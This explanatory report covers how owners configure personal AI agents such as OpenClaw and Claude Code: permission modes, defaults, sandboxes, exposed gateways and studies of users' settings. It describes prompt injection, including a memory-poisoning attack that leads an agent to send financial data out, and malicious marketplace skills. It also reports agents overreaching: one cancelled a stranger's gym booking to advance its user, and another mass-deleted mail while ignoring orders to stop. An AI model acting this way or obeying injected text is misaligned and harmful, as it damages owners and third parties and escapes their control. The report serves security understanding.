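# How ordinary users configure personal AI agents, and why

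## Personal agents and the choices their owners make

A personal agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to act for one person across files, accounts and messages. A chatbot can draft an email asking for a refund, but a personal agent with access to the mailbox can also find the receipt and send the email. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that runs on its owner's machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. It can also run tasks on a schedule while the owner is away. The owner decides what it is allowed to do, and can do so without knowing anything about security.

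### From weekend project to version 2.0

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay, as a tool for sending and answering WhatsApp messages. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) traced the later names through the project's revision history: CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. The change to Moltbot followed trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By February people were using "Claw" for the whole category, which included smaller rivals such as NanoClaw.

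Steinberger joined OpenAI that month, and a non-profit foundation took over the project. By August 26, 2026, the project's page on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Users can star a page with one click, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of use.

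Version 2.0 followed on August 30, 2026, and its developers focused most on making the program easier to install. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, for the news site Help Net Security, that setup now begins by scanning the computer for AI subscriptions and keys the owner already has. The examples in OpenClaw's own announcement come from home life. In one, an agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due.

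### One request, step by step

In another example from the announcement, a man texts his sibling to ask which iPad the sibling bought for their father. The sibling, who owns the agent, tells it to find out and reply.

The owner's instruction first reaches the gateway, the OpenClaw process that connects the chat apps, the model and the tools, and lets the owner control the agent. The gateway checks whether the sender may give the agent orders and attaches the message to a session, the stored record of the conversation. OpenClaw then assembles the text for the model. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this includes the program's base instructions, a description of the installed skills (add-ons, often written by strangers, that give the agent new instructions or abilities) and context files. OpenClaw sends the text to the model, which typically runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic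 or OpenAI. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, points out that OpenClaw can send private emails and files along with it without the owner realising.

A language model produces only text, so it acts by writing tool calls, each of which requests a single operation, such as running a command or sending an email. Here the first call would search the mailbox. OpenClaw checks that the call has the right form, applies any limits the owner has set, performs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model can then write a call to open the receipt and, after reading it, another to message the brother. When it has no more calls to make, it writes a closing reply. OpenClaw delivers the reply to the chat and saves the whole exchange to disk. One sentence from the owner has led to at least three operations on real accounts.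 Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, single out the tool stage as the point where faulty reasoning turns into real action.

Strangers can also influence the agent at this stage, because the model reads the owner's instruction and the contents of the email as one stream of text and may treat a sentence in the email as an order. Text in a web page, email or file that tricks the agent into following a stranger's instructions is called prompt injection. OpenClaw's developers write in its security guide that nobody has solved the problem, and that it can affect even an agent that only its owner can message, because the agent still reads things other people wrote. They call telling the model to be careful "soft guidance only", so firm limits have to come from the software around the model.

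An injected instruction can also take effect long after it is planted, because OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory. IMDA describes an attack that plants two harmless-looking notes. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in a single place when it prepares a financial report, and the other tells it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. When the owner asks for a report weeks later, the agent follows both notes and sends the data out.

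### Seven decisions

How much damage a bad instruction can do depends on choices the owner made earlier or never made. IMDA calls OpenClaw's configuration permissive by default, meaning it is permissive unless the user changes it.

Owners choose which machine the agent runs on, and it inherits the rights of the user account that installed it. On a family laptop, it can open every file that account can, including the passwords and access keys that OpenClaw stores. IMDA advises owners to keep it off any computer with sensitive data and to use a dedicated device or a rented cloud machine. Many enthusiasts have bought a Mac mini for this. A separate computer protects the files on the old one, but it doesn't protect an email account that the owner then connects to the new one.

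**Which accounts and credentials it gets.** Anyone who takes over the agent gains every login it holds. IMDA recommends creating accounts solely for the agent and advises individuals not to use it for financial transactions. Separate accounts limit what the agent can do, though. An agent with its own empty mailbox could never have found the iPad receipt. An agent can also cause trouble in its owner's name without an attacker. Willison describes an August 2026 case in which an OpenClaw agent found that an Australian gym-booking site would let it cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the first person on a waiting list, then told its user, who had been fourth, that they were now third.

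OpenClaw offers four policies for direct messages: ignore them all, accept only listed senders, make unknown senders wait until the owner approves a pairing code, or let anyone in. If the owner lets anyone in, a stranger needs no technical skill to misuse the agent. The developers write that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Group chats raise a similar problem, since everyone allowed to address the agent can direct the same tools and reach the same files.

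**Whether outsiders can reach the gateway.** The gateway can accept connections only from the machine it runs on or from a wider network. An owner who wants to open the control page from elsewhere may choose the wider setting, but without a proper login, anyone who finds the address can use the agent's controls. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, warned that outsiders could read data from a misconfigured control page, and Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that many users were exposing theirs. According to Pogorelec, version 2.0 partly addresses this problem by halting setup when a network installation would have no login.

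**Owners choose which skills their agent installs.** The agent follows a skill's instructions with all the access it has, so the developers tell owners to treat skill folders as trusted code. Many owners get their skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. IMDA cites Koi Security scans that found 341 malicious skills there on February 1, 2026, and 824 by February 16. Some posed as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and delivered a program that steals data from Macs.

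**Whether commands need approval.** A command is a line of text that makes the computer do something, from listing files to erasing them. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* sets out five ways of handling one:

| Mode | A command on the owner's list | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| deny | blocked | blocked |
| allowlist | runs | blocked, and nobody is asked |
| ask | runs | the owner decides |
| auto | runs | a second model allows it, blocks it or passes it to the owner |
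| full | runs | runs |

These modes illustrate most of the subject's terms. An entry on the list is a standing rule, which determines in advance whether a kind of action is always allowed, always asked about or never allowed. In ask mode, the owner gets a permission prompt, which is a request during the agent's work to allow or deny one action. Auto mode adds automatic review, in which a second model allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. OpenClaw's reviewer can allow only commands of low or medium risk, and after three refusals in a row the gateway refers the decision to a human. Full is OpenClaw's bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts. Anthropic's browser extension has an equivalent called "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking".

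In bypass mode, a mistaken or injected command runs before anyone sees it. Standing rules can also permit more than they appear to. An owner who allows Python, a programming language, in effect allows anything that can be written in it, unless another setting makes the agent ask about code typed directly into the command.

Some owners rely on a chat instruction in place of a permission prompt. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue typed several orders to stop from her phone, without effect, and ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. No attacker was involved; this was overreach, an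 action by the agent that goes beyond the task the user gave it. An instruction in the chat can be lost, but the software enforces a permission prompt even when the model no longer has the instruction. For this reason, IMDA recommends enforced approval, especially for irreversible actions.

**Whether a sandbox is on.** A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The owner can block the agent from its working folder, let it read the folder but not change it, or give it full access. With the sandbox off, the agent runs commands directly on the machine. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* lists this as a common pattern for a personal agent. IMDA cautions that the usual sandboxes may not isolate the agent well enough without further safeguards, because a program can sometimes break out of them. A sandbox around the files also does not protect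 connected accounts, so an agent that cannot see the owner's documents can still send mail if it has the password.

The seven settings also depend on one another, so an owner can make choices that each seem reasonable alone but are dangerous together. For example, an agent that anyone can message is a nuisance if it can only chat, but a serious danger if it can run commands. OpenClaw includes a security check that owners can run from the command line, and its developers put the combination of open access and enabled tools at the top of the list of things to fix.

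### Hobbyists and developers

Early OpenClaw owners were probably more technical than the general public. When the project was two months old, Willison marvelled at how fast it was spreading given how awkward it was to set up. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires basic comfort with the terminal, where people type commands. One of the project's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line. Version 2.0, with its simpler setup and school emails, is more inviting to many of the people Shadow warned.

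Much of the best data on how people supervise agents comes from software developers rather than ordinary users. These developers use coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write, change and run code inside a software project. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code stops for the user's review before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead. These choices are close to the ones OpenClaw offers, so the data is useful for studying personal agents too.

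Approval rates among developers are a fairly loose guide to what hobbyists do. A developer can usually read the command in a permission prompt and can often undo a bad edit, because programmers keep earlier versions of their work. A parent whose agent wants to run a line of code on the home computer may not know what it does, and a message sent to the whole class list cannot be taken back. Developers are also more likely to be watching the agent as it works, while the owner of a personal agent may be out with a phone or asleep. It is hard to know whether these differences make developers more or less likely than hobbyists to approve a request. Expertise should help developers catch a dangerous command, but people who use an agent all day see far more prompts and may become overconfident.

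### Four explanations

IMDA says owners should accept the risks of a capable agent deliberately, not because they overlooked a default. There are four main explanations for why owners end up with loose settings, and more than one can apply to the same person. Owners may keep the defaults because changing them takes knowledge and effort. They may tire of permission prompts and start approving them without reading, which is known as permission fatigue, or turn them off. They may understand the risk and accept it, because an agent with very little access is not much use. Or they may believe the agent is more restricted than it is.

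## What is known about the settings people use

All four explanations rest on the assumption that many people run their agents with loose settings. Anthropic can see how developers have configured Claude Code, but there is less evidence about OpenClaw owners. Outsiders can scan the internet for gateways that owners have left open and read owners' forum posts, but neither method reveals most of the settings.

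### Claude Code users, as Anthropic counts them

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash, the program that runs typed commands. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a permission prompt. Five percent of users had allowed every command outright, and another 43% had a rule so broad that Anthropic considers it equivalent in practice. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, hardly anyone who wrote rules kept them all narrow.

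A typical broad rule is `Bash(python:*)`, the Claude Code counterpart of allowing Python in OpenClaw. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule matches every command that begins with "python", whatever code the command includes or runs from a file. That code can delete files, read stored passwords, send data to a website or start any other program. A user with this rule who would never let the agent run `rm`, the command that deletes files, has still allowed it to delete files through Python.

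Forbidding `rm` separately does not prevent this, because a Python script can delete a file without calling `rm`. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that make it ask, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A ban therefore overrides any permission, however specific, but only for the commands it covers. Rules that allow Node.js, which runs JavaScript code, have the same weakness as those that allow Python. In auto mode, Claude Code sets both kinds of rule aside because they would let commands skip the automatic review.

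Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. This figure combines two very different choices, since "don't ask again" may cover only one harmless command, such as listing files. A developer who clicked it once counts the same as one who works in bypass mode every day.

One in four interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so a large amount of work on real projects begins with the prompts already off. The share of users who work this way may be different, since people who dislike interruptions may also start more sessions than others.

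Anthropic has an interest in these numbers, which it published to argue that people review commands badly (they approve 97% of prompts) and that a model should review them instead. It gave no user counts, did not define "active", and did not report how many people with broad rules worked in a sandbox, where such a rule can do less harm. Still, the figures come from recorded behaviour rather than what people remember or admit, and no outsider could count across so many users. The figures also date quickly, because the share of users with broad or other Bash rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks, and in August Anthropic changed the mode in which most new sessions start.

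### Settings files on GitHub

Claude Code keeps a user's saved approvals in a file called `settings.local.json` inside the project folder. The file normally stays on the developer's computer, but some developers upload it to GitHub along with their code. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of these files and in January published how often they contained certain rules:

| Command allowed with any arguments | What it can do | Share of files |
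|---|---|---|
| `find` | search for files, and run other commands on them | 29.0% |
| `rm` | delete files and folders for good | 22.2% |
| `curl` | download from or upload to any web address | 21.3% |
| `git push` | send code changes to GitHub | 19.7% |
| `python` | run any Python code | 14.5% |
| `node` | run any JavaScript code | 14.4% |
| `bash` | run any command | 2.6% |

The danger in the first row is the least obvious. Most people know `find` as a search tool, but its `-exec` option runs another command of the user's choice. A rule that appears only to let the agent search for files is therefore almost as broad as the Python rule.

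Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. Deny rules matter mainly to people who have allowed a lot, because in manual mode Claude Code asks before running most commands that no rule covers. For example, someone who lets the agent use all of Git, the program that tracks changes to code, could add a deny rule to stop it from pushing those changes to GitHub.

Many of the broad rules probably began when a user clicked to approve a request. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code asks for approval, the user can allow the action once or from then on. UpGuard describes how Claude Code proposes a rule after a user has approved several similar actions. To be useful, the rule has to cover commands that are similar but not identical, and in practice it may cover `curl` with every address on the web. UpGuard concludes that a significant share of developers put convenience ahead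 of long-term security, but the saved files can't show motives, because they look the same whether the user thought about the rule or just wanted to get on with the work.

UpGuard went further in its press release of February 4, 2026, announcing that one in five developers had given AI tools unrestricted access to their workstations. The underlying numbers are shares of files, and one developer can own several. The files are also an unusual sample, because their owners uploaded them when most developers keep such files private. Those owners may be more careless than other developers, or they may have uploaded mostly small experiments in which little could go wrong.

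Even so, UpGuard's figures fit reasonably well with Anthropic's. If no file had more than one of the Python, Node.js and direct Bash rules, 31.5% of files would contain one, compared with 48% of users in Anthropic's data. One would expect a gap because a file covers a single project, while a user may work on many. Anthropic's figures are also about five months newer. If Bash rules had spread at the June rate all year, somewhat under 30% of users would have had one in January.

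*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) covers configuration files that teams share on purpose in established open-source projects, leaving out toy and solo ones. Of the 2,525 projects with files for Claude Code, 95.6% had a context file, which contains instructions in ordinary language for how the model should work on the project, but only 16.4% had a settings file. Most of these teams therefore publish no common limits for everyone's agent, though developers may still have their own rules in personal files that stay on their machines.

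Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found even fewer limits. Only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub declared permissions. Madatha, who works for an IT company and proposes a system to manage such files, treats this result as only indicative because the program that searched for permissions was unreliable. Many of the files are also instructions to the model, where one would not expect permissions. A more reliable result is that 58% of the files had only one commit, meaning that nobody had saved a revised version. However, the typical file was only four months old, so some owners may just not have revised theirs yet.

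Developers often write security rules as instructions to the model. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public copies of CLAUDE.md, the context file for Claude Code, and used a language model to pick out 870 security rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample. Yan found that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce only about 4 to 16% of the rules without extra programming, depending on how exact the match had to be.

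One developer wrote that the agent must not run `rails credentials`, and a deny rule can block that command. Another wrote that the agent must never commit secrets or tokens. The built-in controls can't enforce the second rule on their own because they match commands and file locations, and don't check whether a file contains a password. The developer would have needed to add a separate scanner.

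Yan did not check whether anyone had switched on the controls that did match, so we don't know how many developers relied on the sentence alone. The method also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and the sample came from GitHub's search results, which are not random. But the result suggests that published settings don't always reflect what people want, because some people with loose settings have asked for more protection than the settings can provide.

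### Gateways open to the internet

None of these figures describes OpenClaw owners. The only one of their settings that outsiders have observed on a large scale is whether the gateway accepts connections from the internet. Scanning companies send requests to huge numbers of internet addresses and record the responses. They can then search these records for the recognisable title of OpenClaw's control page and count the matches.

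MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, reports that a security researcher identified hundreds of exposed control pages on January 25. The researcher obtained login details for connected applications and got the agent to use its skills. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of instances, or running copies of the program, rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, by January 31. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), published on February 3 by another scanning company, Hunt.io, reports 17,470 instances.

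Later counts of OpenClaw instances diverged. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) cites the same company's research for a total of more than 135,000 by February 12. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070 for March 31. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports from late March of more than 500,000, about eight times the Censys count.

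The highest totals come from a public website, the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* found 250,586 entries there, and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* later reported 605,904. The second article also promotes a commercial service for running agents securely.

Part of the spread in these counts is due to OpenClaw gaining users throughout these months. Li and colleagues describe a wave of adoption in China in March. In January, Censys found more instances in the United States than in any other country, while China accounts for 57% of the Watchboard's later total. But growth cannot explain why two counts from the same week differ by a factor of eight.

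Scanners also count different things. Penligent, a security vendor, says "exposed" can mean that a port (a numbered entry point on a computer) responds, that a control page lacks a strong login, or that the program has a known flaw. Censys' January search looked for pages titled Moltbot or Clawdbot, two earlier names for OpenClaw, and would have missed any page that already carried the new name. Several instances can also share an address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, so counting instances instead of addresses gives a total 40% larger.

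All 63,070 instances in the March count responded to Censys on or about the day of the count, but the Watchboard's total may include some that had stopped responding, since it gives each entry an activity status. The Watchboard also records whether each entry has a login, so its total probably includes protected gateways as well as open ones.

Comparing totals from different scanners can even get the direction of change wrong. CyberDesserts says exposure has fallen sharply since February, which would follow from comparing Censys' 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000. However, Censys' own count had nearly tripled since January. Some of that increase may come from a better search, but there is no sign of a fall in the Censys figures.

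Anyone could reach the gateways of these 21,639 agents, but Censys found that most of the pages it reached required a token, a long password, before a visitor could do anything. That protection may not always hold. SecurityScorecard judged 35.4% of the instances it saw vulnerable to an attack that lets a stranger run code on the machine, while Infosecurity Magazine put the vulnerable share in the company's data at 63%. Those figures concern software flaws and updates more than the settings owners choose.

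It is even harder to establish whether owners chose to open their gateways, and the sources disagree about the default setting. According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from its own machine, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. But SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that the gateway listens on every network connection by default. If so, an open gateway may belong to someone who never touched the setting, whereas on Censys's account something must have changed it.

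Owners may expose a gateway to the internet without meaning to. Li and colleagues attribute exposure to mistakes with Docker, installation on cloud servers or an explicit choice. Docker packages a program in a container, a closed-off environment with everything the program needs. The gateway has to accept outside connections to be reachable from outside the container, and a careless line in the Docker settings can then open it to the whole internet. An owner who copied that line from a guide may not know that the gateway is exposed. A scan can't distinguish this owner's gateway from one opened on purpose.

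The scans probably reflect people who rent servers more than people who run an agent on a home laptop. Home routers usually block incoming connections, which hides the agents behind them from scans, and private tunnels hide agents too. At least 30% of the instances Censys saw appeared to run on Alibaba Cloud, although Censys warns that limits on what it can see may have inflated this share. No one knows the total number of OpenClaw installations, so even a perfect count of open gateways would not show what percentage of owners have one.

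### What owners report on Reddit and GitHub

Forum posts cover more of the settings than a scan does, but only for people who choose to write about them. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), from York University in Toronto, is the largest study of OpenClaw security complaints. The researchers gathered more than 25,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums, written between January and July 2026. Two language models read the posts separately and agreed on 1,218 that might concern security. Human reviewers kept the 162 that described a concrete problem. To check for missed posts, the researchers read 200 that both models had rejected and found none relevant.

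They also collected 358 reports with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180. These come from more technical people, who read the program's code or at least know how to file a bug report. The Reddit posts are closer to the experience of ordinary owners, though it is unclear how many of the writers are hobbyists.

The 162 posts make up less than 1% of the total, but that share is not an estimate of how many owners have a security problem. People use these forums for many reasons, and owners who don't know that their gateway is open won't post about it. The posts that do appear also overrepresent dramatic misbehavior, because it makes a better story than routine work such as filing receipts.

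Akhond and colleagues sorted the problems using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A post could receive several labels. One described an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and a lack of activity records. The 342 posts and reports received 521 labels in total, of which 184 (35.3%) concerned access. The next largest groups were exposure of sensitive data (18.4%), injection (16.7%) and unsafe execution, such as malicious skills (11.7%).

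The 35.3% is therefore a share of labels and doesn't measure how many owners give their agents too much access. The access group includes faulty login checks in the program itself, as well as gateways that owners left open and permissive defaults that they inherited. One owner had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and complained that it "started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram" without permission. The complaint alone doesn't show whether the owner had granted too much access, the agent had overreached or the software had failed.

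The comments under the posts are in some ways more informative. The researchers found 315 with practical advice and split them into 543 suggestions, which they sorted into seven strategies:

| Strategy | Typical advice | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | give the agent an account that can only propose code changes | 27% |
| Isolate the agent | run it in a container or a virtual machine | 17% |
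| Monitor it | keep a record of what it did | 14% |
| Distrust add-ons | write your own skills instead of installing strangers' | 12% |
| Protect credentials | keep real passwords out of experiments | 10% |
| Keep a human in control | approve changes before the agent makes them | 10% |
| Close off the network | keep the gateway off the public internet | 10% |

More than half of the suggestions (the first, second and last rows) are about limiting what the agent can reach, or who can reach it. Only a tenth are about human control, including approval of the agent's actions. So at least some people in these communities know the standard precautions well and don't expect permission prompts to be enough on their own.

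People may not follow the advice they give. Someone who tells a stranger to use a virtual machine may be running OpenClaw on an everyday laptop. People's descriptions of their own habits can also be ambiguous. One commenter wrote of asking the agent for confirmation "before it makes any changes", which could mean an enforced setting or only a chat instruction like the one Summer Yue's agent lost.

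Akhond and colleagues interpret the repeated advice as a sign that users are making up for weak built-in safeguards. That is plausible, but people with a security background give much the same advice about almost any software. The researchers describe their results as a snapshot of reported concerns, not a statistically representative measure of how common the problems are.

### The missing survey

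There is no known survey or telemetry of OpenClaw owners' settings. Without a representative sample, nobody can say what share of owners use bypass mode, turn on the sandbox or keep an agent away from their main email account. The share of OpenClaw sessions that run without prompts could be much higher or lower than the quarter Anthropic reported for Claude Code, because the two programs have different defaults and Claude Code's users are mostly writing software.

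The gap also makes it hard to choose between the four explanations, because each predicts a different pattern that could show up in a good survey. If people keep the defaults, most owners should have the settings their version came with, and those settings should change when a new version changes the defaults. If prompts wear people out, each owner's rules should loosen as the prompts add up. If owners knowingly accept the risk, they should be more permissive when they have little to lose, for example on a spare computer with no private accounts. If owners misjudge what they have allowed, their descriptions of their settings should differ from the actual settings. Testing that last prediction would take both a questionnaire and a copy of each owner's configuration, and no study so far has collected both.

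## First view: users keep the settings they are given

The simplest explanation for loose settings is that OpenClaw comes with them and most owners leave them alone. On this view, the developers configure nearly everyone's agent, and changing the installer would affect users' settings more than any amount of advice. The blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

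### What a new installation allows

In September 2026, Parvez Mohammed of Techlatest.net installed OpenClaw 2026.9.3 from scratch on a Mac. According to ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), an AI-written summary of the test, the gateway accepted connections only from the Mac itself. The interface showed "Default (Full Access)", and the agent could run commands without asking.

In late November, *Exec approvals* in OpenClaw's official manual still listed "full", the bypass mode, as the default for commands that run directly on the owner's machine. *Configuration* lists the sandbox as off by default. If the owner changes neither setting, a command the model writes runs immediately.

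The default limits on outside access to the agent are much tighter. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that a gateway installed directly on a computer accepts only local connections, and that setup creates a token that even local programs must present. The gateway won't start with a blank password or with one of the sample passwords printed in the manual. On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent doesn't act on the message.

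OpenClaw's *Security* states that the program "ships with conservative defaults", whereas IMDA called its configuration permissive. Both descriptions are fair, because the defaults strictly limit who can reach the agent but place few limits on what it can do. But prompt injection doesn't require access to the gateway, and by default only the model's judgement stops the agent from running an injected command.

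The agent can also access passwords and keys. In May, OpenClaw listed where they are stored on disk: the WhatsApp login is in one file, the keys for the AI models are in another, and the program keeps full conversation transcripts nearby.

Version 2.0 improved this in one respect. According to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, the agent can use protected credentials with supported services without the model seeing them. An injected instruction can't make the model repeat a password it has never seen. However, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the stored secrets, so malware that copies files could still steal them.

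An agent with "Default (Full Access)" can also request lasting changes to some of OpenClaw's own settings, and OpenClaw makes permitted changes without a permission prompt. In a more restricted session, a human has to approve them. An agent may therefore change some settings even if its owner never opens them.

The developers chose the no-prompt default deliberately, calling it "intentional UX" (user experience) for a machine with a single trusted operator. Yet OpenClaw's own security check warns about this setting. In the same security guide, the developers advise owners to start with the least access that works and widen it later. They also recommend auto mode, with its automatic review, for coding agents. Owners who want to follow this advice have to change the default.

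### How the defaults changed during 2026

OpenClaw's defaults are hard to pin down because the program changed so quickly. Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days. Old copies of the manual, release notes and security notices still allow a rough comparison:

| Setting | Earlier default | Default in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | ran on the owner's machine without approval | run on the owner's machine without approval |
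| Sandbox | off | off |
| Gateway address | local machine only (February) | local machine only, but every address in a container |
| Login to the gateway | required (February) | required, with a token created during setup |
| Secrets | files on the owner's disk (May) | still on disk, with an option to hide some from the model |

The release notes seem to contradict the first row, because they suggest that owners had prompts until April and then lost them. In January, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) compared the approval system to a safety interlock, in which a command runs only if the policy and the list of allowed commands permit it and, where required, the user approves it. *npm openclaw 2026.4.2*, a copy of the notes for a version released in April, records that commands on the host would now default to "YOLO mode", with no prompts.

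That is probably wrong for most new installations. The January rules applied to commands sent explicitly to the host. According to an early, undated OpenClaw page, commands went to the sandbox unless the owner chose otherwise. But the sandbox was off, so those commands ran on the host anyway, and commands that reached the host this way needed no approval. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026), dated January 12, also describes the sandbox as optional and says that tools run on the host without it.

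The April change therefore made the no-prompt default explicit and extended it to commands that the approval rules had previously covered. By May, OpenClaw described YOLO in its manual as "the default host behavior". By July, it had also fixed the misleading part of the old arrangement, so a command explicitly sent to the sandbox now fails if there is no sandbox instead of running unprotected. Some versions between January and April may have shown more prompts than others.

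Sources also disagree about the gateway's default setting. One Reddit user complained that it shipped open to every network address, and SiliconANGLE reported the same, but the September test found it limited to the local machine. An early version with an open default would explain the conflict, but there is little evidence of one. A GitLab security notice about versions up to 2026.2.9 already describes the gateway as local by default, as does *Network Security*, part of an unofficial guide to OpenClaw. The guide mentions a fallback to 0.0.0.0, which means every network address the machine has, but adds that a gateway set to local stops with an error if it ends up on a non-local address. The notice may not describe every earlier release accurately, so a January version could have behaved differently.

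The installation method is a better explanation. The September test used an ordinary Mac installation. By October, a gateway in a container listened on every address unless the owner changed the setting. If the Reddit user had installed OpenClaw in a container, both accounts of the default could be right.

An open address also doesn't mean that anyone can get access. A February copy of *Access control*, from the same unofficial guide, reports that the gateway refused to start on an outside address without a password or another approved way of checking logins. Version 2.0 moved a similar check into setup.

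One default did become more restrictive for programmers in 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, a new session in a managed worktree (a separate working copy of a code project) starts in workspace mode. In this mode, the agent can read and write files only in that copy, and a second model reviews any command not already on the allowed list. Other sessions, such as one in which an agent watches a mailbox for school notices, still started with full access by default in late November. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists no new configuration options in the November 10 version.

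### Other open-source agents

Developers of similar programs have made different choices. In spring 2026, Hermes Agent, an open-source personal agent from the AI company Nous Research, compared each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and its contents. By default, it prompted the owner before running commands that matched and ran the rest without asking. This spares the owner most prompts, but it only catches dangers on the list.

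Craft Agents, an open-source desktop program, starts in a mode called "Ask to Edit", which asks before Bash commands and other risky operations. Pressing Shift and Tab switches modes, and one mode skips every check.

An agent can evidently be useful even if it asks before running some commands at first. If defaults decide how people configure their agents, the same person should end up with tighter settings on Craft Agents than on OpenClaw. Simply comparing the two groups of users wouldn't prove this, though, because people who want an agent that acts without asking may choose OpenClaw for that reason.

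### Why people leave defaults alone

The best-known study of defaults, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), avoids this problem. It examined a large American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement savings plan. People hired before April 1998 had to sign up to join. The company automatically enrolled those hired later, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out. Everyone could still choose any contribution and any fund.

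By June 1999, 86% of those hired in the year after the change were saving in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had been at the company longer. About three in five savers in the newer group had kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that hardly anyone in the earlier group had picked. New employees had not chosen the company for its enrolment rule, so the difference is good evidence that the default changed what people did.

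*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants in total. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, and in a few studies the default made little difference. The studies mostly covered decisions in areas such as purchases, health and energy, so the average can't be used to predict the effect of defaults in AI agents.

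Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults stick, and all of them could apply to OpenClaw. One is the effort of changing them. The command `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious` makes the agent ask about any command that is not on the owner's list. It takes seconds to type, but the owner has to know that it exists, be comfortable with the terminal and stop the gateway first. According to ClawBeat, version 2.0 also leaves complex settings until after the first conversation. By then the agent already works, so the owner has no obvious reason to look for them.

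People may also take a default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea found signs of this among employees who were not enrolled automatically and had to fill in the form themselves. Those who joined the plan after the company introduced automatic enrollment put more of their money in the default fund than those who had joined before. A hobbyist who sees "Default (Full Access)" may similarly assume that the experts who wrote the program consider full access suitable for most people.

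The third reason is loss aversion, which means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Once an agent has handled errands on its own for a month, having to approve each command feels like losing a feature. The added protection is hard to notice because on most days nothing would have gone wrong without it.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as what they already had. They found no clear link between the size of the effect and how hard it was to opt out. If that holds for agents, making the settings page easier to use would help less than its designers might hope, and the wording next to the default would matter more.

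### A default that many users left

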